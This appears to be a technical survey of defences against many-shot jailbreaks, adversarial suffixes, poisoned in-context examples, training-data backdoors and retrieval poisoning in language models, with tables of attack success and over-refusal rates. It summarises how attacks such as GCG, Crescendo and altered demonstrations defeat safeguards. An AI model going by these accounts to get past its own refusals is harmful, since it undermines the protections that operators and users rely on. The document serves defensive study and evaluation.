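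| Model | GCG success rate | Win rate on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 85%; 13%; 16% | 77%; 37%; 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 75%; 7%; 8% | 91%; 16%; 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11%; 3%; 2% | 86%; 46%; 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71%; 21%; 17% | 91%; 77%; 74% |

Both versions took less than 20 minutes per model. The penalty preserved much more of Vicuna's usefulness but made Llama 3.1 8B even less useful. Mistral-7B had a low attack success rate under either version, but it lost so much quality that this result has little practical value. The tests used optimised strings and rewritten or role-play requests, not many-shot prompts.

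### Clean demonstrations and an altered query

*Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) is a theoretical study of whether a model can acquire robustness once and apply it to tasks it has never seen. The model is a single linear layer that learns to classify inputs from clean demonstrations, and the attacker makes small changes only to the query. After adversarial pretraining, the model could use the demonstrations of a new task to identify features that reliably predict the label, and rely less on weak features that the attacker could easily disturb.

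Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, extended the result to deeper models. The tasks are two-class problems in which each class follows a bell-shaped distribution, and they share the same underlying structure, so new tasks resemble those in training. With T training tasks and N demonstrations per task, the adversarially trained model's error exceeds the lowest that any classifier could achieve by at most an amount proportional to

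1/√T + 1/N

with high probability. The excess disappears as both numbers grow. A model with ordinary training keeps a fixed gap in all but the simplest tasks, however much data it sees.

Kumano proved that this robustness can lower accuracy on unaltered queries and require more demonstrations. In an experiment on photographs from the Tiny ImageNet collection, adversarial training raised accuracy on altered queries from 27.6% to 52.8% but lowered it on unaltered ones from 77.4% to 67.0%.

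The word "universally" in the 2025 title refers to new tasks, not to every kind of attack. The results could matter to a developer who has trusted examples and receives hostile queries, but they offer no guarantee when the examples are hostile. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2026) comes closer to that problem. It trained a decision-making transformer alongside a group of attackers that falsified the rewards in its context. The trained model outperformed standard algorithms, including some designed for false rewards, at choosing between options with uncertain payoffs.

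### What it would take to apply the rule to many-shot prompts

Fu and colleagues did not test whether the square-root rule holds for many-shot jailbreaking of language models. Their longest adversarial string had 120 tokens, about the length of one demonstration in Ackerman and Panickssery's prompts, and it did not work by setting a consistent example. If the rule did hold, it would make defending against very long attacks practical, because the training prompts could be much shorter. For example, if training on 10 demonstrations gave enough protection against attacks with 100, training on 30 would be enough against attacks with 900.

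The proof concerns demonstrations, but it assumes that the prompt also contains clean ones from the real task. In a many-shot jailbreak, all the demonstrations come from the attacker and agree with each other. The regression equivalent would be a prompt whose pairs all fit a different set of hidden weights. A model that learns properly from its prompt would adopt those weights, and no check for outliers would stop it. Li's classification problem is a better match in this respect, because memory competes there with a run of consistent examples.

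The ratio also depends on the unit of length. Training on 10 demonstrations and testing on 30 gives a ratio of 0.55, the same as training on 20 tokens and testing on 120. But if each demonstration has 100 tokens, measuring the same demonstrations in tokens gives a ratio of 0.055. A developer therefore cannot apply a safe ratio from the suffix experiments to demonstrations. Only the prediction that doubling the training length allows for attacks four times as long is independent of the unit.

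Researchers could test that prediction by fine-tuning three copies of one model on many-shot attacks, the first with 10 demonstrations per attack, the second with 20 and the third with 30. Every copy would need the same number of attack examples and the same mixture of harmless prompts. They would then attack each copy with prompts of 10 to 900 demonstrations on harmful subjects left out of training. If the rule holds, the first copy should fail as often at 100 demonstrations as the second does at 400 and the third at 900. If the required training length instead grows in proportion to the attack length, the matching test lengths would be 100, 200 and 300.

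Such an experiment should also measure the slope of the negative log-likelihood and include harmless many-shot tasks. These tasks would help detect a model that has become robust in the same way as the linear one, by attending less to every example.

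## Adding safe examples to the prompt

If demonstrations of compliance make a harmful answer more likely, demonstrations of refusal should make it less likely, and anyone who runs an application can add them without changing the model. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this idea as In-Context Defense, which puts refusals before the user's text. As noted above, Anil and colleagues found it weak against long attacks. SafeEnd, which Chen and colleagues proposed in May 2026, instead adds a single refusal after the user's question. In their main tests, no attack on a model with this defence succeeded more than 5% of the time.

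### Refusals before the user's text

To set up In-Context Defense, a developer gives the model a few harmful requests without any jailbreak and keeps the refusals. The developer then places these request-refusal pairs before every user message. Wei and colleagues found that one or two pairs were enough to weaken several attacks on AdvBench, a collection of about 500 harmful requests. Each table cell gives the attack success rate without the defence and then with two pairs.

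| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG strings found on other models | 60%; 4% | 21%; 0% | 35%; 21% | 1%; 0% |
| PAIR | 59%; 48% | 26%; 2% | 43%; 12% | 20%; 2% |
| GCG against the defended model | 95%; 75% | 38%; 20% | 63%; 24% | not tested |
| AutoDAN against the defended model | 91%; 81% | 54%; 27% | 55%; 23% | not tested |

In the last two rows, the search programs had access to the model's internals and worked with the refusals already in the prompt. The defence still helped, but on Vicuna it lost most of its effect.

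The refusals added at most 2% to the computing time and hardly changed scores on GLUE, a set of language tasks, or on MT-Bench. Wei and colleagues say that their method avoids the false alarms that filters raise, but neither test focuses on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

They explain the method by treating the model as a mixture of a harmful and a safe component, as Wolf and colleagues' theorem does, and their limit on the number of demonstrations an attacker needs has almost the same form. They add a limit for the defender that replaces λ, the harmful component's initial weight, with 1 − λ, the safe component's. If λ is one in a million and each example favours its own component by a log-probability margin Δ of 2, two refusals bring the model's expected harmfulness within 0.1 of the safe component's, whereas an attacker needs nine demonstrations to bring it equally close to the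 harmful component's. But the defender's figure assumes that the prompt contains no attack, and a model with such a small λ would refuse a plain harmful request anyway.

The same mathematics is less encouraging once the attacker has added examples too. If every example has the same margin Δ, the odds of the harmful component after n harmful demonstrations and k refusals are

(λ/(1 − λ)) × e^(Δ(n − k))

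Each refusal cancels one harmful demonstration. Wei and colleagues' own test on Vicuna-7B roughly fits this pattern:

| Refusals | 1 harmful demonstration | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 45% | 87% |
| One | 2% | 38% | 59% |
| Two | 1% | 36% | 56% |

Ten harmful demonstrations worked somewhat better against a prompt with two refusals than five did against a prompt with no refusals. On this account, a single refusal should make almost no difference to an attack with hundreds of demonstrations. Wei and colleagues mentioned that a developer could put the refusals after the conversation instead, but did not test this.

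### How a query's representation drifts

Chen and colleagues first examined how harmful demonstrations change a model's internal state. They recorded the state at the last token of harmful and harmless prompts, each given on its own, and mapped these states in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Harmful and harmless prompts occupied different regions of the map. They then placed one harmful query on the same map after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful demonstrations.

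In both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the query started in the harmful region, where the model refuses. Each increase in the number of demonstrations moved it further towards the harmless region, and after 16 it had crossed over completely. Chen and colleagues call this progressive activation drift.

The measured drift suggests that a long attack makes the model treat a harmful request more like an ordinary one, but the measurements do not show that the drift causes the model to comply. The researchers could test that by pushing the state back towards the harmful region and checking whether the model refuses again. They also plotted only harmful demonstrations, although a series of harmless questions and answers might move the query in the same direction. The measurements stop at 16 demonstrations, whereas the tests of the defence start at 32.

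### In-context learning as implicit fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues interpret the drift as a temporary form of fine-tuning. An attacker with access to a model's weights could fine-tune it by gradient descent to make harmful answers more likely. On this view, reading harmful demonstrations has much the same effect on a single answer, without changing the stored weights. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) had already proposed that models learn from their prompts by carrying out gradient descent internally.

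The version that Chen and colleagues use comes from Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*. Let a be the output of an attention layer for the query alone, and let δ be the change in that output when examples precede the query. The next layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, so with the examples present it computes W(a + δ). Now define

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Because aᵀa equals ‖a‖²,

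(W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ)

The layer therefore gives the same result whether it processes the examples and the query with its usual weights or only the query with slightly altered weights.

This identity is exact, but it holds for any text before the query, including random words, and even for an untrained model. Dherin and colleagues also point out that any sequence of additive weight changes can be written as gradient descent on some loss. It matters for safety whether the implied changes resemble those of real fine-tuning on the same examples. They did in a small transformer that the team trained on linear regression. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the identity but leaves the study of models trained on language to future work.

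Evidence from language models gives less support to the idea that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) compared the two in LLaMA-7B and found that they changed the model's predictions in different ways. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, whereas in-context learning depends heavily on the order. The paper concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis.

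To get from weight changes to drift, Chen and colleagues use a first-order approximation, which treats the effect of a small change in the weights as a straight line. If g_i is the gradient for demonstration i, η is the step size and J describes how the query's representation responds to the weights, the representation shifts by about

−(η/N) × J × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

The researchers say this proves that reading N examples moves the representation in the direction that fine-tuning on them would. But the derivation assumes that the prompt acts like a gradient step, which is the claim in question. The approximation also requires the step to be small, and an attack that reverses the model's behaviour may not be a small change.

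The formula does not predict the observed growth either. If the demonstrations have similar gradients, the sum of those gradients is about N times as large as any one of them, and dividing by N cancels this out. Sixteen demonstrations would then move the query no further than one would, unless η grew with the length of the prompt. The paper's equation for ordinary fine-tuning does not divide by N, so the two equations match only if the step size offsets the division. The theory is best read as an analogy that suggested a defence.

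### One refusal after the question

If harmful examples act like harmful training, a safe example might act like training in the opposite direction. SafeEnd adds one fixed exchange after the attacker's demonstrations and the user's final question. In this exchange, a user asks how to get around security checks and the assistant refuses in two short sentences. The model then writes its answer. Unlike some other methods, SafeEnd doesn't require the defender to detect an attack or choose a refusal that matches it.

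The exchange comes from *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study, involving several of the same researchers, of models that had lost their safety training through fine-tuning. They chose the exchange from 256 candidates because training on it restored refusals while preserving the model's other skills. Fine-tuning a Llama model on 100 harmful answers raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 95.5%, and ten rounds of training on this single refusal reduced it to zero. For a Mistral model, training on the refusal reduced the rate from 98.5% to 16.4%, slightly below its level before the harmful fine-tuning.

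Zhang and colleagues found that the gradients of safety examples lay mostly along a few directions, nearly opposite to those of harmful examples. Chen and colleagues use this finding to explain how one refusal could outweigh many harmful demonstrations. But the gradients came from changing the weights, and the researchers did not measure whether a similar imbalance occurs when a model only reads the examples. They also used the same refusal exchange in every test, so the results cannot show whether it works better than others.

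### SafeEnd's results

Chen and colleagues tested SafeEnd against four attacks. Two were many-shot jailbreaks, one of them a stronger variant called PANDAS. The others, Crescendo and X-teaming, lead the model towards a harmful answer over several turns of conversation. The next table shows attack success rates averaged over the four attacks and two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench.

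| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 45.2% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 68.3% | 40.3% | not tested | not tested |
| In-Context Defense | 66.5% | 38.6% | 45.7% | 38.7% |
| Goal Prioritization | 63.6% | 36.0% | 44.8% | 37.1% |
| MTSA | 33.3% | 18.8% | not tested | not tested |
| MUSE | 30.3% | 17.0% | not tested | not tested |
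| SafeEnd | 2.3% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 2.1% |

The perplexity filter detects improbable text, which a fluent many-shot prompt does not contain. Goal Prioritization generates and ranks five answers. MTSA and MUSE fine-tune the model on multi-turn attacks, so they require access to its weights. The paper's text gives an average of 2.8% for SafeEnd on Llama, but the eight results in its table average 2.3%.

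SafeEnd's benefit varies widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. Many-shot jailbreaking succeeded only about 10% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro even without a defence, and SafeEnd reduced this to between 4% and 4.5%. Most of the improvement on these two models came from Crescendo and X-teaming, whose success rates fell to zero on all four models. These attacks do not rely on long runs of harmful demonstrations, so the theory of implicit fine-tuning does not explain why SafeEnd works best against them. The unrelated exchange at the end may work by interrupting a conversation in which each request builds on the one before.

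As the prompts grew from 32 to 256 demonstrations, SafeEnd also kept the attack success rate at or below about 4.2% on Llama 3.1 8B, 3.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, 2.5% on DeepSeek-V3 and 2.1% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without a defence, the rate on Qwen rose from 22.0% to 39.5% over the same range.

That last result conflicts with the paper's main table, which is described as covering 32-shot attacks but lists Qwen's undefended rate as 39.5%. The table also lists Llama's rate as 63.5%, which is its rate at 64 demonstrations in the test of longer prompts. The main table may therefore show each model's worst result at any length. SafeEnd would still work much better than the other methods, but the size of its improvement at 32 demonstrations is uncertain.

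### Effects on harmless requests

Chen and colleagues measured over-refusal with XSTest and OKTest, two collections of harmless requests, some of which sound dangerous. MUSE, the most effective of the other defences, refused many more of these requests than SafeEnd did.

| Model and test | No defence | SafeEnd | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, XSTest | 9.0% | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| Llama, OKTest | 8.0% | 8.4% | 17.0% |
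| Qwen, XSTest | 19.3% | 19.7% | 25.6% |
| Qwen, OKTest | 1.6% | 3.2% | 11.6% |

General performance also changed little. On Llama 3.1 8B, the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 78.1 to 77.8, and scores on two long-document tests fell by 0.4 and 0.2 points. The extra text added about 0.05 seconds to a 64-shot query, compared with 0.3 seconds for In-Context Defense.

With SafeEnd, the model still solved mathematics problems and answered ordinary requests almost as well as before. These results help to rule out the possibility that attacks fail only because the model fails to identify the user's question, which would not make it any safer. SafeEnd could cause this confusion because it leaves the user's question unanswered and follows it with a different question that already has an answer.

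Chen and colleagues did not measure over-refusal or retained in-context learning on prompts that depend on harmless examples. Suppose a developer gives the model fifty customer messages with topic labels and a new message to label. SafeEnd would insert a refusal between that message and its label, breaking the pattern the model is supposed to continue. The forum moderators described earlier would have the same problem, with the added risk that their examples contain real abuse.

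### Why the position matters

The strongest evidence about how SafeEnd works comes from changing the refusal's position. The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3.1 8B for each position.

| Attack | No refusal | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot, HarmBench | 63.5% | 58.0% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Many-shot, AdvBench | 74.8% | 69.0% | 51.2% | 4.5% |
| Crescendo, HarmBench | 77.0% | 71.5% | 55.8% | 0.0% |
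| Crescendo, AdvBench | 86.2% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 0.0% |

One refusal at the start of the prompt worked almost as well as the ten that Chen and colleagues used for In-Context Defense, which left the many-shot attack on HarmBench with a success rate of 55.0%. Most of SafeEnd's advantage over the older method therefore comes from where it places the refusal.

The theory does not predict this result. Chen and colleagues describe the total shift in the query's representation as the sum of the harmful shift and the safe one, and a sum does not depend on the order of its parts. A version that gave later examples more weight could account for the result, but the approximation does not include such weighting.

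The explanation has a more basic problem when the safe exchange comes after the question. Llama and similar models process text from left to right, so each token's internal state depends only on the text up to that point. A later exchange therefore cannot change the question's representation, although the paper proposes that it pulls this representation back into the refusing region. It can only affect the tokens that follow it, including the answer. Chen and colleagues did not plot the model's state with SafeEnd in place, so their map does not show where the answer begins in that case.

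A simpler explanation is that the model gives extra weight to whatever it read last, which was a refusal. Anil and colleagues' successful cautionary warning also included text after the user's prompt. If recency is the main cause, a one-line reminder in the same place might work as well as an example. Researchers could test this by comparing the two, and by putting the refusal just before the final question, a position that Chen and colleagues did not test. That position would be hard to use in practice, because an attacker may send the whole fake dialogue as one message, and the application would then have to work out where the last request starts.

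### Attackers who know about the refusal

The main paper and its appendix do not test an attack designed to defeat SafeEnd. Crescendo and X-teaming adjust to the model's answers, but Chen and colleagues did not design either to target the fixed refusal. They list more adaptive attackers as a need for future work. The lack of such a test is the most important gap in the evidence, because SafeEnd adds the same text every time and an attacker could learn it from the published paper.

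In-Context Defense reports that adding two example refusals to Vicuna's prompt nearly eliminated the success of GCG strings made for other models. When GCG searched with the refusals in place, however, it still succeeded 75% of the time. The attacker in that second test also had access to the model's internals, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of knowing the defence. SafeEnd may be harder to override because it comes last, and an attacker cannot write anything after it. But the attacker can still write text before it that changes how the model interprets the final exchange.

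Chen and colleagues used LlamaGuard-3 to judge the answers, and they acknowledge that it can mistake safe answers for harmful ones and harmful answers for safe ones. Their demonstrations were also unusually uniform. Every harmful question began with the same three words, and every answer was a bulleted list. This made the experiment easier to control, but an attacker would have no reason to be so consistent.

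### Combining examples with a system prompt

Most applications already have a system prompt, and the effect of safe examples may depend on its wording. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of system prompt. Role prompts tell the model that it is a safe and helpful assistant, while task prompts tell it that its task is to give safe and helpful responses. The researchers added three examples to each, either ordinary questions with answers or harmful requests with refusals. They then applied six jailbreaks, mostly role-play and instructions not to refuse, to the AdvBench requests.

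The numbers here are percentages of safe answers, so higher is better. The last row is Qwen3-8B in a mode that reasons before it answers.

| Model | Role prompt | With ordinary examples | With refusals | Task prompt | With ordinary examples | With refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu 7B | 94.9 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8 | 99.8 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 97.8 | 82.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 95.5 | 95.1 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 83.0 | 92.8 |
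| Qwen 7B | 94.6 | 95.2 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 75.3 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 90.8 | 85.8 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 72.5 | 61.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts. They report average gains of 2.0 and 2.2 percentage points for role prompts and average losses of 6.6 and 8.7 points for task prompts. The largest gain with a role prompt was 4.5 points and the largest loss with a task prompt was 21.2 points, both on Qwen 7B.

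The average losses above include the reasoning model, but the average gains do not. Across all five models, role prompts gain an average of 0.1 points from ordinary examples and lose 0.9 from refusals. Across the study's four datasets, both kinds of example have a slightly negative average effect on role prompts. The evidence that examples harm task prompts is stronger, though the effect varies widely between models, and Qwen3-8B improved with ordinary examples.

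Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to attention. A model divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens in its prompt, so each added example leaves less for the instructions. If the instructions are L₀ tokens long and the examples L_F, their share is roughly

L₀ / (L₀ + L_F)

This argument applies equally to role prompts. The two system prompts are about the same length, come at the start of the prompt, and tell the model to refuse harmful requests, so the formula predicts about the same loss for each. Wang and colleagues say that the examples push task instructions into the middle of the prompt, where models tend to overlook information, but in their setup the examples come after the system prompt.

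The researchers also say that refusals do more damage than ordinary examples because refusals are longer. However, the ordinary example is slightly longer in the only pair printed in the paper, and ordinary examples produced the worst result in the table. The researchers did not measure attention, and they acknowledge that their explanations are hypotheses. They tested only one wording of each system prompt, so some detail of the wording could also explain the difference.

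The attention argument therefore does not explain the results. A good system prompt and good examples can work worse together than the prompt does alone, so developers have to test the combination. This is a particular concern with the reasoning model, which became less safe with either system prompt when refusals were added. All the examples came before the user's request, so the study does not show whether a refusal at the end would have the same effect. Chen and colleagues did not compare different system prompts, so their results do not settle this either.

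### Teaching a model when to use safety context

A fixed refusal in the prompt affects every request, including the great majority that need no defence. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained reasoning models to decide when they need safety guidance. The guidance is a set of written rules rather than examples. The model can look up the relevant rules in a document with 107 entries in 21 categories, such as violence and privacy, and then continue reasoning with them in its context.

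Giving Qwen3-8B access to the document raised its average share of safe answers on harmful requests from 69% to 97%, but also raised over-refusal from 5% to 23%. The model often found a rule that seemed to match a harmless request and refused. A one-sentence reminder in the system prompt gave 84% safe answers and 13% over-refusal.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on about 3,500 examples of reasoning, some with a lookup of the rules and some without. They followed this with reinforcement learning that rewarded safe answers to harmful requests and helpful answers to sensitive but harmless ones. At first the model consulted the rules more and more, because most of its successful attempts included a lookup and training reinforced whatever was common. When the researchers added a small penalty for lookups, the model stopped consulting the rules on sensitive requests within 50 training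 steps. Giving more weight to whichever kind of attempt was rarer worked better.

After this training, Qwen3-8B gave safe answers 99% of the time and refused only 4% of harmless requests. Its average score on general reasoning tests was 80.8%, compared with 83.2% for the untrained model with access to the same document, so the training may have slightly weakened its reasoning.

The same approach might teach a model when to retrieve or rely on safety demonstrations, but the researchers did not try this. They also did not test many-shot prompts, in which hundreds of forged answers could influence whether the model consults the rules at all.

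## Protecting examples that a developer or a retrieval system supplies

A refusal at the end of a prompt can protect an operator from its own users, but it cannot help an honest user who gets a wrong answer because somebody has tampered with the examples. Suppose a film site labels new reviews by prompting a language model with ten example reviews, five labelled "positive" and five "negative". An attacker who wants a bad film to look popular has altered some of the examples, and the operator doesn't know which.

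### What altered examples can do

Random errors in a prompt's examples may do little harm when the task is classification. *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation* (2024) cites several studies that found classification fairly robust to noisy examples, but in its own experiments such examples significantly worsened text generation.

An attacker chooses the errors far more carefully. In a 2023 study, Wang and colleagues changed only letters and words in the examples, and found that the attack grew stronger when the prompt contained more examples to alter. On DBpedia, a topic-labelling task, the attack made 59% of LLaMA-7B's correct answers wrong with one example in the prompt and 98% with eight. On film reviews, eight altered examples reduced the same model's accuracy from 92% to 40%.

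In *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023) appended a few words to each example to push every answer towards "positive". Llama 3.1 8B recognised 81% of the negative reviews in SST-2, a standard film-review dataset, when given eight clean examples, but none when given eight altered ones. The same words also worked on other sets of examples.

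In both studies, the attacker could alter every example in the prompt. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker with less control, who can alter only part of a pool from which the developer later draws examples at random. This attacker doesn't know which model the developer uses or how many examples the prompt will contain. Changes prepared on an open model still reduced GPT-4's accuracy by 10%.

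### Mixing in clean examples

Zhou and colleagues also tested a defence that adds a few clean examples (two, for instance) of the same task before or after the corrupted ones. They compared it with ONION, a filter that deletes words that look out of place. The table shows the percentage of negative SST-2 reviews that each model labelled correctly when the prompt contained four corrupted examples.

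| Model | Clean prompt | Attack, no defence | Clean examples first | Clean examples last | ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 93.8 | 2.0 | 56.0 | 33.8 | 17.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 81.4 | 19.0 | 69.6 | 17.8 | 67.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 88.0 | 13.4 | 68.4 | 13.2 | 23.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.6 | 8.2 | 41.8 | 43.8 | 8.0 |

Placing clean examples at the start restored between 40% and 81% of the lost accuracy, but placing them at the end restored none for two of the models. With either arrangement, Llama 3.1 8B still mislabelled more than half of the negative film reviews, which is worse than random guessing.

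Zhou and colleagues suggest that position matters because the model pays most attention to the first examples, and they illustrate this with attention maps from LLaMA-7B. But the pattern reversed in their jailbreak tests, where clean examples worked better at the end. Against four corrupted examples, clean ones at the start left the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B at 66%, slightly above the undefended 62%, while clean ones at the end reduced it to 9%. This agrees with SafeEnd's results on refusals, but greater attention to early examples cannot explain both the original pattern and its reversal. A developer would have to test both positions on the task in question.

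It is also unclear who would use the defence. An operator who can insert text before the corrupted examples can usually delete them and use only the clean ones. A customer building on another company's hidden prompt has more reason to add examples, but can probably add them only after the hidden part. The defence often failed on reviews when the clean examples were placed there. The researchers did not test suffixes optimised with the clean examples already in place.

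### Clean examples for a backdoored model

Trusted examples can also help when the model itself has a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker plants by poisoning training data. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a rare word, and then gives the label the attacker chose. A company that rents access to such a model cannot retrain it, but can still put trusted examples in the prompt.

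In *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained backdoors into Llama 2 7B by poisoning 10% of its fine-tuning data. For film reviews, their defence used five positive and five negative examples, the same mix as the film site's prompt. They chose the examples at random, by similarity to the new review, or from a set in which ChatGPT had explained each label.

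The next table gives the attack success rate on SST-2 for four kinds of trigger. Back-translation, another defence, translates the new review into Chinese and back to disrupt the trigger.

| Trigger | No defence | Random examples | Examples with explanations | Back-translation | ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 99% | 17% | 10% | 29% | 41% |
| Fixed sentence | 99% | 60% | 53% | 50% | 94% |
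| Biblical style | 69% | 38% | 28% | 31% | 72% |
| Unusual syntax | 100% | 55% | 40% | 34% | 96% |

Examples with explanations worked best against two of the four triggers, and back-translation against the other two. Similar examples did worse than random ones against all four. The defence was much stronger on a task with six types of question, where examples with explanations cut the success rate of the fixed-sentence and syntax triggers from 100% to 0.2%. Accuracy on clean questions fell by about eight percentage points, but accuracy on clean film reviews hardly changed.

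The trigger stays in the new review, but the examples give the model evidence about what the labels mean, and this evidence competes with the association the model learned in training. Mo and colleagues count an example as clean if its label is correct, even if it happens to contain a trigger, because nobody can check ordinary text for every possible trigger.

The defence requires the operator to know the task in advance and to pay for longer prompts. The researchers also tested a method that needs no examples, which was to ask a backdoored Llama 3 8B to reassess its first answer. This reduced the fixed-sentence trigger's success rate on film reviews from 100% to 31%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean reviews, though the model differed from the one in the table.

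### Filtering out suspicious examples

If the operator has no trusted replacements, the alternative is to find the corrupted examples and remove them. A common test is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/m) × log P(text))

where m is the number of tokens. Text whose tokens each have a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. A misspelling usually contains improbable tokens, so it raises the figure.

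Zhou and colleagues found that character-level changes raised perplexity significantly, but the words they added did not. ONION applies the perplexity test to single words, and its results in the first table range from nearly matching the clean examples on Vicuna to no benefit on Llama 3.1 8B. It can also delete harmless words. In Mo and colleagues' tests on film reviews, ONION lowered accuracy on clean inputs from about 97% to 88–90% and made the Biblical-style attack slightly more successful.

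Perplexity filters are even less useful against false text that reads fluently. *Confundo* (2026) describes an attack that plants natural-looking passages in the store a system retrieves text from. Paraphrasing the retrieved passages reduced the attack's success rate on Llama 3 8B only from 88% to 76%, and paraphrasing the question as well reduced it to 73%. A wrong label can also pass the filter, because "positive" and "negative" are equally ordinary words.

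Another approach is to look for examples that disagree with the rest. The film site could hide each label in turn, predict it from the other nine reviews, and inspect the mismatches. This might catch a flipped label, but attacks of the kind Wang and colleagues studied leave every label correct. If the corrupted examples push every prediction towards "positive", the mismatches will be the genuine negative reviews instead of the corrupted ones.

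*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures agreement between retrieved texts without asking a model to judge them. The method forms every subset of a chosen size, represents each as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and finds the smallest ball containing more than half of the points. The subset at the ball's centre supplies the evidence for the answer. On MS MARCO, a set of search questions, the method gave 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate when 20% of the retrieved texts were poisoned.

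It requires most of the subsets to be entirely clean, which is stricter than requiring most of the texts to be clean. With K texts, of which ε are poisoned, and subsets of size n, the condition is

C(K − ε, n) > ½ × C(K, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If two of ten texts are poisoned, 28 of the 45 pairs are clean, so the condition holds. Only 56 of the 120 triples are clean, so it fails. With three poisoned texts it fails for pairs too.

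The theorem limits how far poisoned texts can move the chosen point, but not how much they can change the answer, because two passages may lie close together and differ only in the one fact that matters. Tan and colleagues say they don't assume that clean and poisoned texts are well separated, but a later step in their argument relies on such an assumption. The method is better suited to questions on which several sources should agree than to the film site. Ten good examples there ought to cover different films and opinions, and a review with two altered letters may lie almost exactly where the original did.

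### Voting across isolated examples

The site does not need to detect corrupted examples if no single example can have much influence on the answer. Suppose the site asks the model to label a new review ten times, each time with only one of the ten examples in the prompt, and takes the most common label. Altering one example can then change only one of the ten labels. In the linear models discussed earlier, however, a single corrupted example could contribute any amount to the answer.

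Let v₁ be the number of votes for the winning label with clean examples, v₂ the number for the runner-up, and t the number of corrupted examples. The most damaging change to an example takes one vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. After t such changes, the lead is still at least

(v₁ − v₂) − 2t

The winner therefore cannot change if it leads by more than 2t votes, whatever the attacker writes. If clean examples would give eight votes for "negative" and two for "positive", the lead is six. Two corrupted examples can reduce the result to 6–4 at worst, but three could produce a 5–5 tie.

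The operator sees only the votes cast after the tampering, but the same argument applies to them. If the observed lead is more than 2t, restoring the t original examples could not change the winner. The label is therefore the one the clean examples would have produced, provided that the attacker could corrupt at most t examples. It may still be wrong, because the model can misjudge a review even when all the examples are clean.

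*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence against poisoned training data that divides a training set into separate parts, trains a model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches passages for the model to use when it answers. Its defence, RobustRAG, divides the passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers.

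Their main attacker inserts t passages among the top results, which pushes t clean passages off the end of the list. A lead of more than t among the remaining clean passages is then enough for the winner, because the displaced votes are already gone. The 2t rule applies to the full set of original votes when the attacker may replace any of them.

Votes are easy to count when the possible answers are fixed, but free-text answers can express the same thing in different words, such as "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest". RobustRAG can extract keywords from each answer, count each keyword at most once per answer, and discard those that appear in too few answers. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages. For longer texts, another version adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token using each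 group of passages. Because each probability lies between 0 and 1, a corrupted group can shift a token's total by at most 1.

Xiang and colleagues tested these methods with ten passages from Google Search per question. The table shows accuracy for Llama 2 7B with one malicious passage. The multiple-choice questions use voting, and the other two sets use keywords. The attack in the middle columns is a prompt injection. The last column gives the share of questions that the model is guaranteed to answer correctly whatever the malicious passage contains.

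| Questions | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, defended | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | not tested | not tested | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61% | 64% | 1% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions | 57% | 56% | 2% | 55% | 31% |

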